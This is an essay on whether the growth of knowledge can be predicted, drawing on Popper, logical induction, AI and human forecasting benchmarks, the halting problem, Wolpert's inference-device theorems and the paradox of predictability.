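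This is close to a probabilistic version of Popper's short argument. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point with a murder mystery. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will convince you that Miss Scarlet did it, you already believe it today. A superintelligence would face the same limit. It would probably have credences nearer to 0 or 1 than ours on most questions, but wherever it was still unsure, it could not expect its credence to rise or fall on average.

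But Popper's conclusion about history does not follow from the rule. The doctor can't foresee the result of her trial, but she can say how likely each result is and order supplies accordingly. If a government had good probabilities for every important discovery of the next fifty years, it could plan quite well without foreseeing any of them for certain.

A superintelligence could get such probabilities only for discoveries that somebody has thought of. The doctor can calculate her average because she knows both possible results and what she would conclude from each. A physicist in 1890 could have given some probability to "a theory nobody has imagined yet". But to calculate how probable nuclear weapons were, he would also have needed to know how likely that theory was to make them possible, which he couldn't judge without knowing the theory. He could only have used a rough record of how often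 new theories had led to new weapons. That record would have had some value, but nobody could have based a sensible defence policy on it.

### Learning by thinking

People also discover things without making any new observation. In September 1994 the mathematician Andrew Wiles was ready to give up on repairing a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to do it. Ordinary probability theory can't represent such a discovery, because it requires a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of mathematics to be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved.

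Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a theory of good reasoning that allowed for this kind of ignorance. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit. Roughly, this means that no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is "efficient" if a computer can work out its trades without the calculation growing explosively long. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm and prove that it is a logical inductor.

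Such a reasoner can be confident of a theorem long before anyone proves it. Suppose a simple procedure lists one statement a day, and every statement is a theorem. If the reasoner kept setting low prices for them, a trader could repeatedly buy a share cheaply, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. So the reasoner must learn to set prices near one dollar by the day each statement is listed, even if the proof takes far longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced true results without proving them. After checking enough of these results, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one.

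Unlike a program that names only the formulas it has already proved, a logical inductor can forecast that a statement will be proved before it has the proof, but someone has to supply the statement.

The rule about average future credences also survives, approximately. In the notation of *Logical Induction*,

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)].

Here φ_n is the statement being considered on day *n*, P_n is the reasoner's credence on that day, f(n) is some later day, and E_n is what the reasoner expects on day *n*. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So a reasoner that will have years to think about a conjecture can't expect, on average, to end up more confident in it than it is now. If it did expect that, it should raise its credence today.

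Obeying the rule isn't yet a reason for a reasoner to trust its later beliefs. In a shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in some statement. It expects to learn later whether the statement is true, and then to become certain of the opposite. Its expected later credence is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5, so it obeys the rule even though it expects its later belief to be wrong.

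Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later have a credence above *p* in a statement, then on that supposition its credence now should be at least about *p*. For example, it may think a conjecture is unlikely today, but its credence in the conjecture *given* that it will one day be more than 95 percent sure of it will be at least about 0.95, so it expects its later self to change its mind only for good reasons.

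A reasoner should not always adopt the credence it supposes it will have later. Consider a statement that is true exactly when the reasoner's later credence in it is below 0.5. If the reasoner supposes that this credence will be 0.5 or more, it can infer that the statement is false, so it should not adopt that credence. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the present reasoner know its later credences only with limited precision. This problem is separate from the question of why a predictor can't work out all its own later results exactly.

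"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and because most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be very long. Another limit matters more for Popper's argument. A logical inductor assigns credences to sentences in a formal language fixed at the start. Mathematicians can define many new concepts in such a language, but the proofs don't show that a logical inductor would come up with the useful ones.

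Even so, the theorem shows that a reasoner can have good grounds for trusting its later beliefs without knowing what they will be. Popper sometimes wrote as if we could say nothing about our future knowledge because we can't foresee it. A planner that trusts its later beliefs in this way has a practical reason to put off decisions that can wait.

### How well do people and AI systems forecast?

None of this shows how good anyone's probabilities are in practice. Masrani quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied "superforecasters", people who regularly predict world events better than others. Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. His superforecasters did well mainly on questions that would be settled within about a year.

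Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a live tournament and found that it did not do significantly better than answering 50 percent every time. By 2024, the combined forecasts of twelve language models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people over three months.

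*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so that a model can't have read the answer during training. *Foresight Arena* reports early scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters, about 0.121 for the general public, and about 0.136 for the best models. The models improved to about 0.122 when the researchers showed them the human crowd's forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, but they were then partly copying people.

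Those were models from 2024. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, after adjusting for question difficulty. Based on the models' trend, it expected them to catch up around the end of 2026, though it allowed for a date as late as January 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people were still well ahead early in 2025. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites the site's report on its contest for the first quarter of 2025, titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

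These contests mainly measure how well people and models forecast ordinary events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another AI forecasting system, criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings and the Metaculus series for including questions about podcast rankings. To answer them well, a forecaster needs to know how such numbers usually move, but nobody has to discover anything. A model that beat every superforecaster on such questions would be very useful to a government, but its success would not be evidence against Popper's claim that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge.

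Other researchers have asked models to predict the results of experiments, which comes closer to forecasting the growth of knowledge. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 couldn't have read about, the correlation was 0.90. The model did at least as well as the human forecasters they compared it with.

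This counts as forecasting new knowledge, because nobody knew the results before the experiments. But the experimenters had already chosen the question and designed the test, so the model only had to predict the size of the effect. Most of the experiments also concerned how ordinary people react to messages and stories, and training on a vast amount of human writing probably helps a model predict such reactions.

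Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested language models on a harder subject in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real result and one with a changed result, and asked which was real. The models were right 81 percent of the time on average, and the experts 63 percent. This is almost exactly Gordon's multiple-choice exam, because someone else had written both answers.

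*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether language models and human experts could predict which of two ideas for improving AI systems would work better when tried. On questions about language processing, a specially trained model was right 64 percent of the time, while human experts were right 49 percent of the time, about the same as chance. The model was also right 64 percent of the time on unpublished ideas. Models without the special training did no better than chance. So a machine can gain a modest advantage in judging which ideas will work, once someone has thought of them.

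In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted, among other things, how well AI systems would do on certain tests by the middle of 2025. Both groups underestimated how well the systems would do. On a set of competition mathematics problems, superforecasters had given a 9 percent probability to the score that AI systems actually reached, and AI specialists had given it 21 percent. An AI system also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, although superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent probability to this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6 percent.

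Of all these tests, this one comes nearest to the growth of knowledge in Popper's sense, because AI systems could reach those scores only after researchers had found new ways to build and train them. The forecasters had to predict only how much difference the new methods would make, not what they would be, and they were still badly wrong. Four or five questions about a single field can't show that such forecasts always fail, and the specialists did better than the superforecasters, so knowing the subject seems to have helped. Still, the errors would not have surprised Popper. Anyone who took his argument as a reason to expect less progress would have done even worse, because unforeseen discoveries can speed up a trend as well as stop it.

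Contests of this kind cannot measure how well people foresee a discovery that nobody has conceived of, because whoever writes the questions would have to conceive of it first. In January 1895 an organiser could have asked physicists whether anyone would build a better electric lamp within the year, but would not have thought to ask whether anyone would photograph the bones inside a living hand, which Wilhelm Röntgen did that December.

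## Why can no predictor foresee all of its own future results?

Popper wanted to prove a limit on prediction that no better machine could remove. Past forecasts can't establish such a limit, because they show only how well people and machines have done so far. His proof was meant to show that a predictor trying to predict its own future results will get the answer only after the event. He first gave it in the 1950 paper "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", and then at greater length in *The Open Universe*, which he had nearly finished by 1962.

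### Prediction from inside the world

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, later nicknamed Laplace's demon, that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment. Popper gave the name "scientific determinism" to the doctrine that a predictor could in principle deduce any event in advance, as precisely as anyone asked, from the laws of nature and a description of some earlier state of the world. He also required the predictor to be part of that world, which he called "predictability from within" (quoted in Izolda Takács, *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*).

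Unlike a demon outside the universe, a scientist is always part of what they have to predict. Popper thought that physicists had already accepted the stricter requirement that the predictor be inside the world. Werner Heisenberg had argued against determinism on the grounds that nobody can measure a particle's position exactly without losing track of its momentum. His argument works only if determinism implies that somebody inside the world could find out both.

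According to Takács, Popper's predictor knows all the laws of physics and can do any mathematical or logical calculation it needs. It is also a physical thing and part of the system it is trying to predict. She uses the example of a chess machine to show how much such a predictor has to know. A computer that can only do arithmetic can't predict the chess machine's moves unless somebody gives it a full description of how the machine chooses them. A predictor of everything would need such a description of everything, including itself.

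Popper's argument doesn't depend on how much a predictor can store, but some people reject Laplace's claim because the description it requires is so large. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, believed in Laplace's demon when he was about sixteen. He later gave up the belief because no calculator smaller than the universe could hold all the necessary information.

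### A prediction that arrives too late

Suppose a machine starts predicting at nine everything that will happen in its laboratory by noon. Popper's reasoning then goes roughly as follows.

1. The machine's own work is a physical process in the laboratory, so anything it prints before noon is one of the events it has to predict.
2. To deduce what it will print, it has to find the result of the calculation that produces the printout.
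3. That is the calculation it is now doing, so it will have the result when it finishes and no earlier.

The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem. He spends a year writing his autobiography and covers only the first day of his life, so the longer he writes, the more he has left to write about.

Popper tried to make the argument more exact by considering predictors with the same structure. Suppose one of two identical machines has to predict what the other will print. If it works through the other's calculation step by step, it can't have the answer before the other prints it, because both run at the same speed. A faster machine could predict a slower one, but a machine predicting itself has no speed advantage.

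This assumes that the predictor has to go through every step, which is often false. If a program counts to a billion and then prints "finished", anyone who reads its code can tell at once what it will print, and so could the program if it could read its own code. A less trivial shortcut is the formula that David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published in the 1990s, which gives a distant base-16 digit of pi without the digits before it. People who calculate trillions of digits use it to check the last ones. A machine could use the formula on Monday to print a digit that its ordinary calculation would not reach until Friday.

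Popper could reply that the shortcut has brought the discovery forward to Monday, so by that evening the digit is no longer a future result. This is the argument about the wheel applied to a machine, and it has the same limits. On Monday the machine may also know that it will finish on Friday, and that about a sixteenth of the new digits will probably be sevens.

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist who proved later theorems on the subject, criticized Popper's version in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He dismissed two of its numbered assumptions, along with the idea of structurally identical predictors, as "formally meaningless". One difficulty is that if one machine carries a description of the other, and the other carries something else, they start in different states, so it is unclear in what sense they are alike. Popper's reasoning is easy enough to follow, but a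 proof needs definitions that can settle such questions.

According to Takács, Popper argued in 1950 that having a separate machine do the predicting doesn't solve the problem if the predicted machine receives information about the predictor. The predicted machine's behaviour then depends partly on what the predictor does, so the two form a single system and the predictor must again predict itself. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor that watches from a distance and keeps its forecasts secret.

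### A question with no right answer

A second argument does not depend on how fast a machine runs. Takács traces it to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "This statement has no proof from these axioms." A similar question for a predictor is "Will your answer to this question be no?"

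Suppose a machine is asked to predict whether its answer to this very question will be no. If it answers yes, it is wrong, because it didn't answer no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because it denied that it would answer no by answering no. If it stays silent, it has made no prediction. More knowledge or a faster processor wouldn't help, because both possible answers are wrong.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 how to get the same result without the words "this question", so the result doesn't depend on that wording. Suppose a program called Oracle can examine the text of any program and correctly report whether that program will ever stop on a given input. A programmer could then use Oracle to write another program, Contrary, which works like this.

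1. It takes in the text of some program.
2. It uses Oracle to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text.
3. If Oracle reports that it would stop, Contrary runs for ever. If Oracle reports that it would run for ever, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it runs for ever if Oracle predicts that it will stop, and stops if Oracle predicts that it will run for ever. Oracle is wrong either way. Since Contrary would be easy to write if Oracle existed, Oracle can't exist. Computer scientists call Oracle's task, predicting whether a program will ever stop, the halting problem.

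Mathematicians call the method a diagonal argument because of how it looks in a table. Here, each row shows what one program does with various texts.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | **stops** | runs for ever | stops |
| Program B | stops | **stops** | runs for ever |
| Program C | runs for ever | runs for ever | **runs for ever** |
| Contrary | runs for ever | runs for ever | stops |

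Contrary does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every program in the table in at least one place. If the table included Contrary's own column, Contrary would differ even from itself.

Turing's theorem is about whether programs *ever* stop. No real machine runs forever, but the same method works with a deadline. Suppose a program could predict what any program on the same kind of computer will print by noon, and always finished by eleven. Somebody could then write a program that runs this predictor on itself, gets the prediction by eleven, and prints something else at five past eleven. So no predictor can be right about every program and always finish well before the deadline. This is close to Popper's conclusion that self-prediction comes too late, and it doesn't require defining when two predictors are structurally identical.

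The argument also shows that such a predictor must fail on a machine that contains the predictor and acts on its output. The argument does not rule out correct predictions about a machine that only adds up invoices.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert's theorems show that no predictor can foresee all of its own future results, even if it is more powerful than any computer Turing described, or if the true laws of physics permit something we now think impossible. Wolpert (2017) states the theorems more simply in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* than he did ten years earlier.

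Wolpert starts from what prediction, observation and memory have in common. In each, someone prepares to answer a question about the world, then gives an answer that may be right or wrong. He calls anything that does this an *inference device* and describes it with a few symbols.

- *U* is the set of all possible histories of the universe, and *u* is any one of them.
- *X*(*u*) is how the device is set up in history *u*, including the question it has to answer.
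- *Y*(*u*) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.
- Γ(*u*) is the fact in question, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon.

A device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, it has a setup *x* such that in every history where *X*(*u*) = *x*,

*Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 if it doesn't.

So the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another that does the same for "Will it be clear?" The definition is also generous in giving a device credit for being right by accident, which makes it more impressive when Wolpert shows that a device can't infer something.

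His first result is that for every device, there is something it can't infer. Let Γ be the device's own answer, *Y*. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees the right reply to "Is your answer no?" It would have to answer yes in exactly the histories where it answers no. Neither more computing power nor faster-than-light signals can produce such a setup. Wolpert points out that even including the correct answer in the device's program wouldn't help.

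Wolpert argues that Laplace could not get around this by building a second demon for the questions that defeat the first, then a third, and finally an overseer to choose which of them should answer. Laplace and all his demons can be treated as one large device, and the theorem applies to that device too.

His second result is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are *distinguishable* if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other, so asking one a question never limits what someone can ask the other. One device infers another if it infers the other's answer.

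To prove it, suppose that they could. Then device 1 has a setup *x*₁ that guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂, because it must be able to answer "Is device 2's answer yes?" Device 2 has a setup *x*₂ that guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, because it must be able to answer "Is device 1's answer no?" Since the devices are distinguishable, there is a possible history in which both setups occur. In that history

*Y*₁ = *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁,

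which is impossible, because *Y*₁ is either 1 or −1.

Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists, Bob and Alice. Somebody asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right if their answers match, and Alice is right if they differ. So one of them must be wrong, however clever they are.

These results fit Popper's argument badly in one respect. He thought self-prediction fails because it comes too late, but Wolpert's proofs don't depend on timing. They apply equally to a device that answers after the event, so no device can infallibly remember everything either. That doesn't mean we know as little about last year as about next year. If the theorem limits knowledge of the past and the future equally, it doesn't seem to explain why future discoveries should be especially hard to know.

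The theorem about two devices suggests a reply. Marshall (2018), in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, explains that in Wolpert's framework the same scientist at two different times counts as two devices. Suppose the devices are Bob today and Bob tomorrow, and Bob has a perfect memory. Today somebody asks him, "Will you answer yes tomorrow?" Tomorrow they will ask him, "Did you answer no yesterday?" If he answers yes today, he will truthfully answer no tomorrow, so his prediction is wrong. If he answers no today, he will truthfully answer yes tomorrow, so he is wrong again. This happens even if he knows in advance what tomorrow's question will be. A scientist who can always remember his past answers therefore can't always predict his future ones, provided other people are free to choose the questions. Since people usually remember their own recent conclusions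 much better than they predict later ones, this gives Popper some of the asymmetry he needed.

### From one predictor to a society

Popper extended his result to whole societies because he considered the argument purely logical. The extension only requires treating a society as a single predictor, much as Wolpert treated Laplace and his demons. If a hundred research institutes pool their data and publish one joint forecast, together they act as one complicated machine, and the argument applies to their forecast.

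The extension is sound, but it covers only what the group can foresee about itself. It doesn't rule out a member who can foresee what the others will learn. Wolpert's theorem allows for such a member. Among any number of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, one may be able to infer all the others, though at most one can. Marshall reports that Wolpert jokingly calls a related result the "monotheism theorem", because it allows a universe to contain at most one device that knows as much as any device could.

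Predictions within a group can also form a ring, in which Bob predicts Alice, Alice predicts Carol, and Carol predicts Bob. Wolpert shows that such a ring is possible if any two of them can be asked any questions, as long as those two questions limit what the third can be asked. If all three can be asked any combination of questions, at least one of them can't always predict the next. Suppose Bob has to match Alice's answer, Alice has to match Carol's, and Carol has to give the opposite of Bob's. At least one of them will be wrong, as in the case with two people.

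Popper was right that a society can't predict all of its own future knowledge, but the reason may lie in a small part of that society. Even a national forecasting office that correctly predicted every discovery made elsewhere couldn't predict all of its own results. This would hardly matter if the office worked on obscure questions that nobody else cared about. But if doctors and engineers used its results every day, the office couldn't fully predict their work either, because it wouldn't yet know what it was going to tell them.

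### What a predictor can still foresee about itself

People often predict their own future states correctly. A chess player who has found a forced mate in three knows her next moves, whatever her opponent does. A program that copies files can often estimate fairly well when it will finish. Even some of the strange questions used in these proofs can be answered correctly. A machine asked "Will your answer to this question be yes?" will be right whether it answers yes or no.

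The proofs also don't identify any fact about the world that no predictor could foresee. Wolpert shows that every device fails on some question, but also that for any given question, some possible device gets it right. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because his lenient definition counts a device as right even if it is right by accident. Still, a question that one machine can't answer correctly may be easy for another, as when Alice can see that Bob is about to answer no.

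The theorems also apply only to devices that guarantee a correct answer in every possible history. Wolpert found that much of the limit on two devices disappears if they may sometimes be wrong. On a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance, two distinguishable devices can each predict the other with an accuracy arbitrarily close to 1, if the pairs of questions they cannot both answer correctly are possible but very rare. For example, Bob and Alice can both be highly accurate if people hardly ever ask one of them to match the other while asking the other to differ.

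The limit applies again if the questions are statistically independent. Suppose Bob and Alice each get one of two questions, chosen by separate tosses of a fair coin. Wolpert proves that the product of their accuracies then can't exceed 1/4. Both can reach 1/2, for example, by always being right on one question and guessing on the other. If Bob were perfect, Alice's accuracy would be 0, because whether their answers matched would depend only on Bob's question, and she couldn't make them match or differ as her own question required.

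Real forecasters are somewhere between these two cases, since scientists neither pick their questions by tossing coins nor carefully avoid the awkward ones. A physicist who wants to know how often her laboratory's results will hold up doesn't need perfect self-knowledge, and a rough record of past results may be enough.

In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said of Wolpert's theorem that such a limit had "always seemed pretty obvious" to him. He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, but thought spelling out the assumptions could be useful. Popper had expected a reaction like this, conceding that readers might accept his logic but see no importance in it.

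Neither Turing's method nor Wolpert's shows that the results a predictor can't foresee include ones that change history. Both prove that any predictor has limits, but they do so with questions that nobody would ask except to make a predictor fail. A machine could fail every question of the form "Will your answer be no?" and still correctly predict every vaccine that human researchers will develop in the next thousand years.

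Popper has to rely on his short argument to cover the results that matter. By that argument, a machine that could reliably predict the full content of all its future discoveries would have none left to make. Such a machine would have finished learning, which is not a contradiction, and the diagonal argument doesn't prove that no machine ever could. So Popper's case for statement 2 still depends on the assumption that the predictor has more to learn, as it did when he was arguing about human scientists.

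### Unpredictable but perhaps determined

Separately from his case against historicism, Popper used the proof to defend human freedom, which he thought scientific determinism stood in the way of. Takács reads him as concluding that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, even if the laws of classical physics are true. But that doesn't follow from the failure of self-prediction alone. The future could be fixed even if no predictor could foresee all of its own part in it, just as a film's ending is fixed although its characters can't know it.

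Popper seems to have seen this. Maynard Smith reports that Popper did not think anyone could refute determinism of this philosophical kind, and wanted to show only that science gives us no reason to believe it. Popper's reasons included his proof and the fact that a tiny error in measuring the present can grow into a huge error about the future. Maynard Smith did not dispute the proof, and called it "reasonable" to hold that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He objected to Popper's further claims about free will. Popper and the neurobiologist John Eccles thought that something immaterial could make a brain cell fire. Maynard Smith replied that he was writing his review of his own free will, and that his wishes could still be physical states of his brain.

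In *Popper on Determinism* (1995), the philosopher Peter Clark warns that it is hard to define determinism without making it either trivial or much too strong. Popper's version is strong because it requires both that the future be fixed and that somebody inside the world be able to calculate it. The future could be fixed even if nobody could calculate it. Clark cites work by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who found cases in classical physics where a computable starting state leads to a later state that no computer can calculate. One example is the equation for the motion of a wave, in which the starting state completely determines the later ones.

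A determinist can therefore accept everything that Popper, Turing and Wolpert proved. But determinism does not rescue historicism. A Marxist might be right that all of history, including every invention, was settled long ago, but he set out to predict it, which requires being able to work it out beforehand.

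## What happens when people learn what has been predicted of them?

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper imagined somebody predicting that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Anyone who believed this would sell on the third day. Prices would then drop a day early, and the prediction would be wrong. A prediction can also come true because people believe it. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail may lead so many depositors to withdraw their money that the bank does fail.

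Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event. In the Greek legend, an oracle foretold that Oedipus would kill his father. His parents abandoned him as a baby to prevent this, so he grew up without knowing them and later killed his father on the road, thinking he was a stranger. Without the prophecy, Oedipus would probably have grown up at home and recognised his father.

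For a time Popper thought that this effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, since planets do not react to predictions about them. He gave up the idea because in biology, too, expectations help to bring about what is expected. The effect is still a problem for anyone who thinks, as he did, that scientists in every field should test theories by their predictions. An economist with a bad theory may forecast a recession and then cause it by frightening companies into cancelling their investments. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that Popper never managed to remove the inconsistencies this caused in his work. Economists can avoid some of the trouble by keeping a forecast sealed until the event is over, but not if the forecast is meant to warn people.

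### The machine with two bulbs

Takács adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton to show that even a very good forecaster cannot always allow for people's reactions before publishing a prediction. A superintelligent predictor called SIP9000 faces a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, exactly one of which will light at noon. By 11:59 it must press a button if it predicts blue, and leave the button alone if it predicts red. It knows all the laws of nature and exactly how the box works, it can calculate without limit, and somebody has told it that the builders only wanted to make it fail.

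Inside the box, a simple circuit checks the button at 11:59. If SIP9000 has pressed it, the red bulb lights at noon, and if not, the blue one does. So SIP9000 is wrong whatever it does. Refusing to answer doesn't help, because leaving the button alone counts as predicting red. Turing's program Contrary had to run a predictor to contradict it, but this box doesn't have to calculate anything, because SIP9000 gives it the prediction.

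The puzzle goes back to two philosophical papers of the 1960s. In 1960 Donald MacKay considered a brain that worked as mechanically as a clock. Scientists might calculate what its owner was going to do, but telling her would change her brain, so their calculation would no longer describe it. In 1965 Michael Scriven described someone who wants to do the opposite of whatever a predictor expects. Nobody tells him the prediction, but he has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so he works it out himself. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, but the box also does the opposite of what is predicted, and it isn't human.

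Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, traced the problem to three conditions.

1. The predictor is part of the world it predicts, so its prediction is a physical event in that world.
2. Somebody or something reveals the prediction to the person or machine it is about.
3. That person or machine then does the opposite.

Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the outcome, with 0 for red and 1 for blue. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the box sets *A* = 1 − *P*. Together these give *P* = 1 − *P*, so *P* would have to be one half, which is neither red nor blue.

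More knowledge doesn't help SIP9000 announce a correct prediction. If it always leaves the button alone when it can't find a consistent answer, then everybody, including SIP9000, knows that the blue bulb will light. But SIP9000 still can't announce this without making it false. A faster processor doesn't help either, because the box has a full minute to react after the deadline.

If any of the three conditions fails, the difficulty disappears. SIP9000 could leave the button alone and seal the word "blue" in an envelope, and its prediction would be correct. An observer outside the universe could also predict the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws of nature and the state of the world in the morning already settle both *P* and *A*. An outside observer's prediction is a third quantity, which it can choose to match *A*. SIP9000 has no third quantity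 to adjust, so it succeeds only if the laws happen to make *P* and *A* equal.

### What the machine shows

Takács reports that another philosopher, Victor Gijsbers, rejects the first two conditions. Gijsbers thinks it is enough that the subject can carry out the same procedure as the predictor, since it can then work out the prediction without being told and do the opposite. This is Scriven's version with a proof modelled on Turing's treatment of the halting problem. If Gijsbers is right, even an observer outside the universe will fail when it predicts by a procedure that something inside can carry out.

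In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) replied that the halting problem cannot explain every case. Nothing about the box is undecidable, because once we know what SIP9000 does when it is stuck, we can calculate which bulb will light. He accepted that Gijsbers's own example was technically correct but found it too artificial to reveal much about how people deal with predictions. He also argued that an outside observer could switch to a different procedure, and the subject could not respond because it would never learn of the switch. But he admitted that nobody has made clear what powers such an observer is supposed to have, and suggested that philosophers should perhaps drop the idea.

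For forecasts about society, the case with the button is usually more relevant, because voters read polls but don't simulate polling companies. Gijsbers's case becomes relevant when the two sides have similar abilities. For example, two trading firms that use nearly the same software can each work out much of what the other expects, even if neither publishes anything.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that a prediction is itself a cause. In the box, every chain of causes from the past to the bulb passes through SIP9000's own announcement. To predict the bulb, SIP9000 would first have to predict its own prediction, and doing so would give it a reason to change that prediction. She calls such effects interference, and notes that they hardly matter to a forecast of the tides in New Zealand but can ruin a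 forecast of the stock market.

She also argues that nothing inside the universe could have all the information that SIP9000 is supposed to have. Sunlight takes more than eight minutes to reach the Earth, and nothing travels faster. So at 11:59 SIP9000 can't know about a flare that erupted on the Sun at 11:51, although the light from it will arrive before noon. There is always something that could affect a later event but that no predictor could know about yet.

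This is true, but it doesn't seem to explain why the prediction about the box fails, because a solar flare is very unlikely to change which bulb lights. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst responds similarly to the suggestion that SIP9000 fails because it can't measure anything with perfect precision. Engineers could make the box sturdy enough that small errors wouldn't matter. He proposes instead that the laws of nature are only patterns in everything that ever happens, including what the box does at noon, so a predictor can't know them all beforehand. That is a large conclusion to draw from one example, and someone who doesn't already find this view of laws attractive may prefer to leave the impossibility unexplained.

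Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks there is very little to explain. Pressing the button turns on the red bulb, so the rules require SIP9000 to predict an event while acting in a way that prevents it. Similarly, nobody can truthfully say "I am not speaking" aloud, but we do not conclude that silence is unpredictable. The logic seems right, but it leaves open how often people react to real forecasts as the box does, which economists have studied more closely than philosophers have.

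### How a published forecast can come true

Counting the possible responses to a prediction suggests that revealed predictions can come true in more than the exceptional cases Rummens and Cuypers expected. A box with two bulbs could respond to the button in four ways: always light red, always light blue, light the predicted bulb, or light the other one. Only the last of these defeats every prediction. More bulbs allow more responses, but the share that defeats every prediction always stays below 37 percent. People don't choose their reactions at random from such a list, so the count doesn't measure how often real forecasts can succeed, but it does show that failure isn't the normal result of letting an outcome depend on a forecast.

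In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in another article, asked whether a social scientist could publish a forecast that would stay correct after people reacted to it. Simon was answering critics who said that social scientists could never match physicists because their predictions affect what they study, according to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), which set out to refute him.

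Suppose a polling company publishes a forecast that a share *p* of voters will vote yes in a referendum. Some people like to be on the winning side, so the actual share depends on the forecast:

*f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.3*p*.

If the company publishes 50 percent, 55 percent vote yes. If it had published 55 percent, 56.5 percent would have, and if it had published 56.5 percent, almost 57 percent would have. Each forecast is closer than the one before. The company can find the correct one directly by requiring the forecast to equal the result:

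*p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, so 0.7*p* = 0.4, and *p* ≈ 0.571.

If it publishes 57.1 percent, 57.1 percent will vote yes. This is a self-consistent forecast, or what mathematicians call a fixed point of *f*.

Such a forecast exists for any reaction that is *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If the company forecasts 0 percent, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if it forecasts 100 percent, the result can't be higher. Because the result changes without jumps, it must equal the forecast for some forecast from 0 to 100 percent. Simon used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as prices and wages.

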